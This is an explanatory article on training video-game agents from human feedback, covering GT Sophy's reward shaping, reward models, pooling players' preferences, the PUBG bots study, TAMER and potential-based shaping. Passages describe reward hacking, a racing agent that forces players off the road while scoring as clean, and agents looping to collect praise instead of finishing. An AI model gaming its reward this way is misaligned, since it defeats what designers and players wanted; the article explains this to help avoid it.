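# Training game agents on human feedback, and judging whether they behave as designers and players want

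## Game agents, rewards and human feedback

A game agent is a program that controls a character or a side in a video game. It can be the opponent in a racing game, a teammate in a shooter, a villager in the background, or a test player that runs through unfinished levels to find faults. For decades, programmers wrote the rules for agents' behaviour by hand. Many newer agents are trained with machine learning. The program plays the game a very large number of times, and a training algorithm keeps adjusting it to raise some measure of success.

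That measure can come from the game, as a score or a win. It can also come from people, who watch the agent play and indicate whether it behaves as they wanted. The game's measure is far easier to obtain. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, found that the field has stronger shared benchmarks for play within fixed rules than for the experience of human players, so a developer can test whether an agent wins more easily than whether people like playing against it.

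### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the game and uses its policy to pick an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. The game then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward for that step.

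*Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017), an early survey, explains that games fit this scheme well because they already limit what a player can do at each moment and usually keep score. The reward may arrive constantly, as when points tick up, or only once, at a win or a loss. With a single final reward, the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions deserve the credit. Open-world games do not always offer a clear reward.

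What the algorithm maximises is the return: the sum of the rewards over a stretch of play, often with later rewards counting for less. In the standard form that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, it is

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Both the game and the policy may involve chance, so the goal of training is the highest expected return, the average over many plays.

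The discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, matters more than it seems to. Sony AI, Sony's research company, built the agent GT Sophy to race in the PlayStation series Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent's discount factor as 0.9896, and the agent acted ten times a second. At that rate, a reward between six and seven seconds away counted for half as much as an immediate one, and a crash two corners later counted for rather little.

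### A racing opponent that is hard to beat but fair

A designer may want a racing opponent that is "hard to beat but fair". Players understand this phrase, but to train a policy, someone has to turn it into rewards. GT Sophy, which raced against champions in 2021, is the best documented attempt to do this, and the difficulty its makers ran into remains.

GT Sophy's observations included the next six seconds or so of road, as 60 points along each edge and along the centre line, together with the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. Its actions were two numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle and brake and one for steering. The main reward was the distance the car had advanced along the track since the previous step. The algorithm received this reward ten times a second, whereas a reward for winning would come only at the end of the race. The team added penalties for leaving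 the course, hitting a wall and, on most tracks, letting the tyres slip. Adding rewards or penalties to speed up learning or steer behaviour is called reward shaping.

This reward was enough for a car alone on the track. Within a day or two, the agent was lapping faster than 95% of the human players in the team's reference data. With other cars around, the same reward produced a poor racer. The policy would learn to follow a fast opponent rather than overtake, since following earned plenty of reward for progress and overtaking risked a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on a nearby car and a matching penalty for losing it.

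Fairness was harder because human stewards review each racing incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. The rules they apply are ambiguous and depend heavily on context, such as how the contact affected the cars involved. The game flagged contact between cars but did not indicate who was to blame. When the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team therefore penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for the kinds that were probably unacceptable. At Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, raising the general penalty alone made the agent very timid, so the team added a separate penalty for collisions it defined as unsporting, such as running into the back of a car on a straight.

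The size of a single penalty can make an agent drive too aggressively or too cautiously. Suppose a completed pass earns 30 points and any contact deducts *c* points.

- With *c* at 10, ramming past the car ahead earns 30 − 10 = 20. Waiting behind earns nothing, so training favours the ram.
- With *c* at 200, a careful pass with a one-in-five chance of a touch is worth 30 − 40 = −10 on average. The policy learns to stay behind.
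- With *c* at 100, ramming loses 70 and the careful pass gains 10, which looks right.

Even when *c* is 100, the agent receives the full penalty if the driver ahead causes contact by braking early, but no penalty for forcing a rival off the road without contact. Tuning *c* cannot fix this, because the reward contains no information about who was at fault.

Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Gran Turismo's website that the team had underestimated how hard it would be to race people without being "overly aggressive or overly timid". In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On from Nature Cover to Open Frontier*, the researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had no precisely defined rules and no dataset to learn from.

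In July 2021, the racing agent GT Sophy beat three top drivers on lap time, but a team of four GT Sophy cars lost the head-to-head event to four human drivers by 86 points to 70. A revised version won the October rematch 104–52. These results are good evidence that the agent is hard to beat, at least for champions. For an ordinary player, however, an opponent that wins every race is closer to impossible than to hard, and a win rate does not distinguish the two.

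Measuring whether an agent wins does not show how it won. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) warns that racing models that leave out sportsmanship may drive too aggressively because such driving is optimal for winning. Researchers have responded by measuring conduct separately. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) mainly measures how far the agent is ahead of or behind its best opponent, but also records how long it is in contact with other cars.

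A more basic problem is that a designer may not want the best driver. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) treats racing as a space of possible behaviours, in which one designer might ask for speed and another for a cautious style. Sony AI (2025) released GT Sophy 2.1 to Gran Turismo 7 players that March with the stated aims of enriching the experience and inspiring people to improve their driving, neither of which can be measured by the agent's lap times.

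### How people can inform training

If the score cannot express what the designer wants, people have to, and there are four main ways to do it. They can give live feedback, marking moments as good or bad while the agent is learning. They can make preference comparisons, watching two short clips of recorded play and saying that one is better, that the two are equal, or that they cannot be compared. They can provide demonstrations by recording their own driving for the policy to copy, which is called imitation learning. Or they can write instructions, such as "leave room on the outside of the corner", which software turns into rewards or judgements.

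This list is not complete. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also discusses corrections and implicit signals such as facial expressions. But the four listed here cover most of what developers do with game agents, and each requires something different from the person giving feedback. Our designer may not drive well enough to demonstrate a lap that is hard to beat, but can still tell at a glance that a pass was dirty. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine, even when they have the skill.

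People can't judge every moment of the thousands of hours that an agent drives, so the usual solution is a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements and whose output serves as the agent's reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a process that alternates between two phases. First, the system selects stretches of play, people judge them, and the reward model is updated to fit their judgements. Then the agent continues playing, receives rewards from the model, and updates its policy to increase its return. People don't need to be present throughout, because the reward model also scores play that nobody has watched.

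The reward model is meant to estimate a true reward function, but Metz and colleagues point out that such a function might not exist where people can judge the result only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. Fairness is plausibly judged this way.

### What "does it converge?" can mean

When people train agents on human feedback, asking whether a run has converged conflates three questions: whether training has settled, whether the policy does well on the learned reward, and whether designers and players accept the behaviour. Each question needs different evidence.

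Training has converged when the policy and its measured reward have stopped changing much. For the time trials, GT Sophy trained for nine or more days after it had passed most human players, and accumulated over 45,000 driving hours, until its lap times stopped improving. Wurman and colleagues found that versions saved after convergence still differed in small ways. For example, one was slightly better at using another car's slipstream to pass but slightly worse at a chicane. Developers therefore have many candidate policies after convergence and no automatic way to choose among them.

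Learning can stall at mediocre driving, so a flat training curve does not show that the policy is good. To measure how well the policy does on the learned reward, a developer has to run it in new races and add up the rewards the reward model assigns. A high total is only limited evidence that the policy is good. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward model learns to predict which of two stretches of play a person prefers, but is then used for a different purpose, training an agent. A reward model that predicts these preferences well may still lead to a suboptimal policy.

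The people whose judgement counts have to decide whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable, including in situations that training did not include. Sony's team filtered its saved policies by measures such as lap time and collisions, then scored the remaining ones on a fixed set of racing situations. A committee reviewed the scores, plots and videos and picked the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. Those policies competed in a round-robin tournament, and test drivers then raced against the finalists. The team considered the drivers' subjective reports when making the final choice.

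The first two answers can be yes when the third is no. Suppose a studio trains its racing opponent on comparisons of clips, nearly all of which show two cars on an open stretch of road. The judges prefer quick, clean passes to bumps, and the reward model predicts their choices well. Training levels off, and the policy gets a high return in new races. After the game ships, the opponent dives up the inside of a crowded first corner and takes the full width of the road on the way out, so the player alongside must leave the track or crash. The cars never touch, and the reward model scores the move as a quick, clean pass, but the player considers it cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want.

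Engineers, not a reward model, set GT Sophy's rewards, but the same gap appeared. When Wurman and colleagues trained versions with parts of the collision penalty removed, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. These versions still scored points in team races, so counting points would not have exposed the fault.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a one-sentence request for an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and maintaining good sportsmanship, and had it write the reward functions. Between rounds of training, either a person or a language model commented on the best agent so far. The team trained the final agents for about as long as a production version of GT Sophy, then checked them against limits on collision time and time off the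 course. The full system tried several reward functions in each round, and with a person commenting, all ten of its final agents stayed within the limits. When a language model commented instead, only three of ten did, although one of those three finished higher on average than the GT Sophy baseline. A simpler version, with a person commenting but only one reward function per round, got eight of ten agents within the limits.

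These limits only approximate fairness. The team set them from the worst values among five GT Sophy runs, and the number of seconds in contact doesn't show who was to blame. All the human comments came from one of the researchers, so the result is better evidence for the value of having a person in the loop than for what players in general would accept.

The same team asked ten other people who knew the game to watch pairs of agents, without knowing which was which, and choose the one whose driving better fitted the instruction. The raters agreed with one another 78.54% of the time.

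## Stating the behaviour wanted and choosing whose judgement counts

Before collecting feedback, somebody has to decide how the agent should behave and whose judgement will determine whether it does. A designer who doesn't work on the training code often makes the first decision. The second is harder because designers, referees and players want different things, and players disagree with one another.

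### What designers complain about

Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who build game agents, seven at big-budget ("AAA") studios, four at independent studios and six in research labs. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared topics and room to ask follow-up questions. The researchers sorted over 21 hours of interviews into recurring themes. Interviewees complained that designers had too little control over agents, that each round of changes took too long, and that judging the result was subjective.

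Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, summarise the findings as two problems, a lack of expressive control and inadequate workflows. Expressive control means being able to specify how an agent does something as well as what it achieves. A monster that hunts the player has to hunt the way that monster would, and a single odd action can break the illusion. Many designers therefore stick with hand-written methods such as finite state machines, in which an agent switches between a few modes ("patrol", "chase", "flee") according to fixed rules. Adjusting the rules takes a long time, but when the monster does something silly, a designer can find the rule responsible and change it, whereas a neural network has no such rule.

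The workflow complaint is that designers decide on style but engineers write the AI, so a designer who wants a slightly bolder opponent has to ask an engineer to change the reward and train the agent again. Aytemiz and colleagues say such a change can take weeks of distributed training.

Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are. The interviews also date from 2020. Ma and colleagues have since shown that a language model can do some of the engineer's work by writing the reward functions. This does less to reduce the waiting, because each new reward function still needs a training run.

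### What playing time shows about players

A designer who approves an agent's behaviour is only guessing that players will like it. Studios can easily check that guess by counting the hours people play.

A recent example is PUBG: Battlegrounds, a shooter in which dozens of players land on one map and fight until a single person or team is left. New players kept losing to veterans and giving up, so in 2020 the developers added computer-controlled opponents, or bots, to some matches. In July 2026 the Polish technology site Chip.pl reported that after the change, players spent about 50% more time in the game and played 28% more matches with friends.

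The second figure is a mistake. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026), an account from one researcher's university, gives 49.3% more playing time each week and 16.7% more games. Time spent playing with friends rose by 27.7%, but the number of games with friends rose by only 8.8%. The error may come from looser wording in the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026), which mentions a 28% increase in "team play".

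The study behind these reports is *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, for the journal *Information Systems Research*. They followed 3,798 PC players week by week from December 2019 to August 2020. Because nobody assigned players to bots at random, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in play among people who started playing matches with bots, and subtracted the change over the same weeks among people who played only against humans. This should cancel out anything that affected everyone equally in a given week, such as a lockdown.

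The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path without the bots, which is debatable here. According to the online appendices for *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, the people who went on to meet bots already played more. The researchers matched similar players across the groups and got nearly the same result. They also found that earlier play did not consistently predict who would enter a match with bots, or when. Still, people can meet a bot only by playing, so someone whose interest was reviving anyway could end up in the bot group for that reason. The researchers calculated that the playing-time result would stop being statistically significant if some unmeasured trait made one of two otherwise similar players' odds of playing with bots 1.8 times the other's.

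The bots probably did keep people playing, since every version of the analysis shows an increase, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the 50% figure is not stable. Most players in the sample played very little, and the estimated gain was about a quarter of a game and two and a half minutes per week, averaged over all weeks, including those with no play. With so many zero weeks, the percentage increase depends heavily on the statistical model. The main model gave a 16.7% rise in games and an 8.8% rise in games with friends, while a model designed for counts gave 78.1% and 82.9% on the same data. Replacing the week-by-week adjustment with the number of confirmed US Covid cases lowered the estimated effect on playing time (measured on a logarithmic scale) from about 0.5 to 0.28.

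The bots were also weaker than the publicity suggests. The University of Florida describes them as "just a little worse than the average human player". The researchers measured skill by the average distance at which a player eliminates an opponent, and 92.5% of the people in the sample did better than the bots. Distance is a rough measure of skill, but this result puts the bots well below the average player.

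Even if the bots did cause people to play more than they would have without them, that would not show which bot behaviour people liked, because the study had only one kind of bot. People might have played for just as long with a bot that flanks, hides and panics convincingly as with one that merely aims badly.

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that easier wins gave players confidence, and confident players felt able to contribute to a team. But they measured confidence by the distance at which players eliminated opponents, and responsibility to the team by the number of assists. Weaker opponents could raise both numbers without changing how anyone felt. The researchers also interviewed ten players, several of whom talked about gaining confidence. Unsurprisingly, all ten said they would rather keep playing after a run of eliminations than after a run of none.

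What the players believed also matters. They knew that some opponents were bots but usually could not tell which until they looked at the records after the match. Yang told George Mason University that a win can feel less valuable when the opponent is obviously artificial. Chip.pl's writer concludes that the design comes close to manipulation, because players credit their own skill for a win that the developers had made easier. The concealment was only partial, and players who wanted human opponents could choose modes without bots. Even so, a person could play for longer because of the wins and then wish the bots had not been there after learning how the wins came about. A studio that wants to know whether players approve of the bots has to ask them, preferably after telling them what they were playing against.

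### Writing a brief that an agent can fail

A brief is the written statement of the behaviour a designer wants. "Hard to beat but fair" is a good first line for a brief, but no agent can clearly fail it, so a team can always persuade itself that its agent has passed. The team can fix this by splitting the line into parts that a program can measure and parts that a person has to judge.

In an example from Aytemiz and colleagues, a designer asks for a racing agent that finishes a level in 30 seconds while driving as recklessly as possible. The 30-second finish is a minimum requirement that a clock can check, while recklessness is a style that the designer teaches by watching short clips and picking the ones that show more of it. They tried the clip method only on a simplified two-dimensional navigation task, so it is not yet evidence about commercial games. Separating minimum requirements from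 style is still useful to a team that trains its agent in some other way.

For the racing opponent, a brief might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real team would set them from trial races.

| Part of the brief | How to check it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to beat | Lap time, against the player's own best | Within 2%, on every track |
| Hard to beat | Races won against players of similar speed | Between 50% and 65% |
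| Fair: contact | Seconds touching other cars | Under one second in 95 races out of 100 |
| Fair: conduct | Judges watch passes and collisions without seeing the measurements | At least 90 incidents in 100 judged acceptable |

The upper limit on wins keeps the opponent beatable. Without that limit, a faster agent would always seem better.

The last row needs examples, since judges given only the word "fair" will each apply their own meaning. The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in one respect:

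- Accept a late-braking pass in which the agent leaves a car's width of road on the way out of the corner. Reject the same pass if the agent takes the full width and the other driver has to leave the track.
- Accept a light touch on a car that braked far too early. Reject an equally light touch on a car that braked normally.

The cars never touch in the first pair, and in the second they touch for the same length of time in both examples, so the contact measurement is identical within each pair. This is why the brief needs both rows. The team can use some of these examples for training but should keep others back to test whether the agent can handle cases it hasn't met.

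Each row is a separate requirement with its own pass mark. If the team added the rows into one score, a very fast agent could offset bad conduct with good lap times, much as agents gained from ramming when the collision penalty was too small.

A team should set its pass marks before training starts. After weeks of training, with a release date coming up, 84 acceptable incidents out of 100 will start to look close enough to a pass mark of 90. Judges also get used to an agent they have watched for a fortnight. The first brief will often be wrong, and a team that starts without a precise definition of good conduct, as Sony's did, will learn a lot from its first few agents. It should be free to rewrite the brief, as long as it records the change and tests the next agent on races that nobody has used yet.

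A brief should also name the judges. Race stewards know the rules of the sport, the designer knows what kind of game is intended, and players know whether they enjoyed the race. A legal move can still spoil the race for a player. If the brief doesn't name the judges, the job tends to go to whoever is available, as it did in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

### What happens when judges are pooled

Even well-chosen judges disagree, as the raters of the Gran Turismo agents sometimes did. Some disagreement is noise, as when a judge blinks or clicks the wrong button, and collecting more judgements and averaging them reduces it. Some comes from differences in taste, which averaging doesn't resolve. Showing judges the same pair twice helps to distinguish the two, because judges who repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other probably want different things.

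Suppose a studio has an aggressive racing agent, a cautious one and one that mixes the two styles. Of the players who judge them, 60% prefer the aggressive agent to the mixed one and the mixed one to the cautious one. The other 40% have the reverse order of preference. The studio collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of agents and trains one reward model on all the comparisons.

In every pair, the more aggressive agent wins 60% of the comparisons. The usual comparison model assigns each agent a reward and assumes that a larger gap in reward means a higher win rate for the agent with the higher reward. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for aggressive, 0 for mixed and −0.27 for cautious. A gap of 0.27 corresponds to a 57% win rate, and the gap of 0.54 between aggressive and cautious corresponds to 63%. Neither matches the true 60%, because the model places all three agents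 on a single scale, where the gap between aggressive and cautious must equal the sum of the other two gaps.

The agent that maximises that reward drives aggressively all the time, because driving aggressively earns 0.27 and anything else earns less. This agent is the last choice of 40% of the players. Training for this reward doesn't produce the mixed agent, even though it was nobody's last choice.

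Even if the vote were closer, at 51 to 49, the aggressive agent would still have the highest reward, though the rewards would be only about 0.03 apart. The reward model can represent the disagreement as a small gap, but training discards that information by favouring the behaviour with the highest reward. The training curve would show nothing wrong, since the policy has found the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

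Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Imagine that the same players had rated each agent out of ten:

| Agent | Rating from the 60% | Rating from the 40% | Average over all players | Rating from the less happy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Cautious | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 4 |

These ratings fit the comparisons exactly, yet the pooled comparison model ranks the aggressive agent first even though it has the lowest average rating. A studio that wants the highest average should ship the cautious agent, and one that wants to avoid making any group miserable should ship the mixed one. More data would not settle which agent to ship, because the three rules differ in whose enjoyment they count. A studio also can't simply trust the averages, because one person's 7 may be another's 5.

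### When preferences go round in a circle

The 60–40 case has a majority order, but some cases don't. Suppose a third of players rank the agents, from best to worst, aggressive, mixed, cautious; another third rank them mixed, cautious, aggressive; and the rest rank them cautious, aggressive, mixed. Two thirds of players then prefer aggressive to mixed, two thirds prefer mixed to cautious, and two thirds prefer cautious to aggressive. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each player's ranking is consistent.

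One person's preferences can be circular too. Someone might choose the aggressive agent over the mixed one, and the mixed one over the cautious one, for the excitement, but then choose the cautious agent over the aggressive one because the contrast makes the shoving obvious.

A reward model can't represent circular preferences among three agents, since three rewards can't each be larger than the next all the way round. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best fit gives all three agents the same reward. The studio would conclude that players are indifferent, although in every pair two thirds of them prefer one agent to the other.

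Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey methods that don't assume a single ranking. Researchers developed these methods for language models, so how well they carry over to game agents is an open question. The methods treat training as a contest between two policies, each trying to produce behaviour that people prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing. In the basic method, a policy at that point wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival.

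In the circular example, the equilibrium agent picks each style in a third of its races. An agent that sticks to one style loses two thirds of its comparisons with one of the other styles. Cai and colleagues describe a measure of this weakness, the duality gap, which is zero for an equilibrium policy. A policy that is always aggressive has a gap of one third, the difference between the two thirds of comparisons its best challenger wins and the one third it wins itself.

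Training does not always reach the equilibrium. A policy that only learns to beat its latest rival will cycle from mixed to aggressive to cautious and back to mixed without settling. Some of the methods in the survey guarantee only that the average of all the policies from training approaches the equilibrium. Others guarantee that the final policy does, which suits a studio better because it usually ships one version.

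An agent that changes style from race to race may also annoy people. The judges compared only three consistent agents, so the studio would have to test an unpredictable one separately.

These methods don't help the minority in the 60–40 case either. The aggressive agent wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others, so it is the equilibrium as well as the top of the pooled ranking. Dropping the assumption of a single ranking solves the problem of circular preferences, but accounting for outvoted players requires a different method.

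### Giving different players different agents

The most direct solution is to stop pooling the players' comparisons. The studio trains one reward model on comparisons from players who like aggression and another on comparisons from players who don't, then trains a separate agent with each model. In the example, this gives every player their first choice.

Training a separate model for each group leaves less data for each one. If a thousand comparisons split into 600 for one model and 400 for the other, the smaller group gets the less reliable model. The studio also has to know which group a new player belongs to. It could ask newcomers to choose between a few pairs of clips, or guess from how they play. Guessing may mislead, because people who drive aggressively may not enjoy opponents who do the same.

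A menu setting can let players choose how aggressive they want their opponents to be, which avoids having to guess their preference. The policy receives this choice as an input along with its other observations. Cai and colleagues describe similar methods for language models, in which a list of weights determines how one model balances several objectives.

Moving such a slider smoothly can make the agent jump from fully aggressive to fully cautious. Suppose the first group's model gives the aggressive, mixed and cautious agents rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the second group's model gives them −1, 0 and 1, and a designer blends the two according to the slider. At 70% aggression the blended rewards are 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the best policy is fully aggressive. At 30% it is fully cautious, and at exactly 50% all three tie. One fix is to ask judges which clip better fits "medium aggression", so that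 the middle setting has its own target.

PUBG's developers gave players a cruder choice, between matches with bots and matches without them. The study's results suggest why one setting would not suit everyone equally. The researchers split players into two halves by how many opponents they had been eliminating before the bots arrived. Playing time rose in both halves, but the effect was about 30% larger among the weaker players on the study's logarithmic scale.

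Settings work best when each player has a separate opponent. If a player who loves aggression and one who hates it are in the same race, the same computer-controlled car has to drive against both. The studio can put them in separate races, which shrinks the pool of players available for each match, or it can choose a compromise level of aggression.

If it picks a compromise, it again has to decide whose enjoyment counts. Cai and colleagues describe some methods that combine the satisfaction of different groups into one objective, and others that protect the groups that would do worst. They note that the outcome of the first kind depends strongly on the formula used, as it did in the table of ratings. They also warn that people may misreport what they want to pull the result their way. For example, a player who would be happy with the mixed agent but expects everyone else to vote for aggression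 has a reason to claim to want the most timid driver possible.

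## Adding human praise or a preferred style to the game's reward

The obvious way to train an agent for both the measured and the judged parts of a brief is to turn a person's judgement into a number and add it to the game's reward. The person might give that judgement live, by pressing a key while the agent plays, or in advance, by teaching a network to recognise the preferred style. Either way, the combined reward can favour behaviour that neither the game's designers nor that person wanted.

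### Training an agent with two keys

The best-known method for live feedback is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for people who can tell good play from bad but may not know how to program. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent ignores the game's own reward and learns a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any situation. At each step:

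1. The program reads the trainer's feedback since the previous step. If there is none, it leaves the model alone, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may just have stopped paying attention.
2. If there is some, the program compares it with what the model predicted and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. The model predicts the feedback for every action now available, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

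The second step requires knowing which action the trainer was reacting to. This is easy in Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds in that test, and people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit from each of the trainer's key presses over several recent actions, according to how likely each action was to have prompted it.

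For Mountain Car, they assumed that a press came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the latest action gets no credit because it is too recent. The action before it gets 25% because only part of that step falls inside the range, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback, without adding up predicted future feedback, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences. For example, a person who approves of a Tetris move has presumably thought about the gap it leaves.

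Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each game could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. A genetic algorithm from earlier research eventually cleared over 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games to do so and showed no learning in the first 500. In Mountain Car, the average TAMER agent collected more reward over 20 attempts than two conventional learning agents, although the agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than one of the conventional agents.

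Knox and Stone needed a way to measure success, so they told the trainers to aim for the highest game score. The experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can quickly teach an agent a known goal. They didn't test whether an agent could learn a style that only the trainer had in mind.

The results also suggested using people's feedback early in training, when it helps most, and the game's reward later for fine-tuning. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, then studied how to use the two together.

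### Why praise fails as ordinary reward

The simplest way to combine human feedback with the game's reward is to add a value for each key press to that reward and let a standard algorithm maximise the return. This can go wrong even when every press is sensible.

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth +1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The trainer scolds the agent with −0.3 whenever it steps away and praises it with +0.5 whenever it returns.

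- If the agent steps onto the goal, it earns 1 and the game ends.
- If it paces away and back, it earns −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.175. The next lap starts two steps later, so it counts for 0.95² = 0.9025 as much, and so on. Endless pacing is worth 0.175 ÷ (1 − 0.9025), or about 1.8.

The policy with the highest return paces for ever and never finishes.

The agent would finish if the discount factor were reduced below about 0.917. But at ten steps a second, a reward one second away would then count for at most 42% of its full value, which is too short-sighted for most games.

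*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier researchers often ran into such "positive reward cycles" when they treated human feedback as reward. Rewards written by engineers can also cause these cycles. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward on every lap. Human feedback has also trapped agents in Atari games.

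TAMER avoids the trap because it considers only the feedback for the next step. If the trainer praises stepping onto the goal and scolds stepping away, the agent steps onto the goal. But the trainer has to do all the thinking ahead. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later variant, VI-TAMER, that adds up predicted future feedback with a discount factor close to 1. This lets the agent plan ahead, but it also means the agent could again gain positive feedback by going in loops.

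### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent can receive extra reward without any danger of loops if the reward has a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called it potential-based shaping. The engineer gives each state *s* of the game a number, its potential Φ(*s*), which might reflect how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the extra reward

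F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, but has to give back what it gained when it leaves.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a stretch of play that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …
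= −Φ(s₀)

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. With a discount factor below 1, the term left at the end shrinks to zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the agent's starting state. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the policy that was best without shaping is still the best. If the game can end, the final state needs a potential of zero, or finishing would add a bonus or penalty.

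In the pacing example, the state next to the goal has a potential of 0.5, and the goal and the state further away each have a potential of 0.

| Move | Shaping reward | Game's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal | 0.95 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Back towards it | 0.95 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.475 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Onto the goal | 0.95 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A lap away and back is now worth −0.5 + 0.95 × 0.475 = −0.04875, so endless pacing is worth −0.04875 ÷ 0.0975 = −0.5. Finishing is worth 0.5. The gap is still 1, as it was before anyone added praise, when finishing was worth 1 and pacing 0.

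The trainer's original −0.3 and +0.5 can also fit the formula, but only if stepping onto the goal earns about 1.8 in praise on top of the game's 1, a figure no trainer giving feedback by keypress would work out. Finishing would then be worth 2.8 and pacing 1.8.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any other kind of change to the game's reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the engineer knows more about the game.

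*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based rewards made training only marginally faster. They were much more tolerant of changes in their size, though, which matters to a team that has to guess the weights.

Because of this guarantee, potential-based shaping can't make the agent adopt a style that conflicts with the task. If the game rewards only winning, and shoving other cars aside is the fastest way to win, shoving is still the best policy however high a potential the designer gives to clean driving. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for agents that learn by estimating the value of each action, this shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. The designer's preference therefore acts as a first guess, which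 the agent revises as it gains experience.

This kind of shaping is useful when a designer wants the agent to learn the same task sooner. A designer who would accept a slower lap in exchange for cleaner driving wants a different best policy, so they have to change the reward in a way the theorem does not cover.

### Praise that depends on how good the agent already is

People change their feedback as a learner improves. A parent claps when a toddler takes three steps, but not when a ten-year-old does. Everything described so far assumes instead that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it happens.

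MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and told them that their dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a roundabout route that avoided them, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50.

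The dogs were not actually learning. Each walked twice in its usual way, and then every dog took the roundabout route. The researchers compared ratings for the first step of that third walk, which was identical for everyone. People who had watched a bad dog rated the step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 for those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 for those who had watched a good one. The bad-dog average was only just distinguishable from zero, but it differed clearly from the other two.

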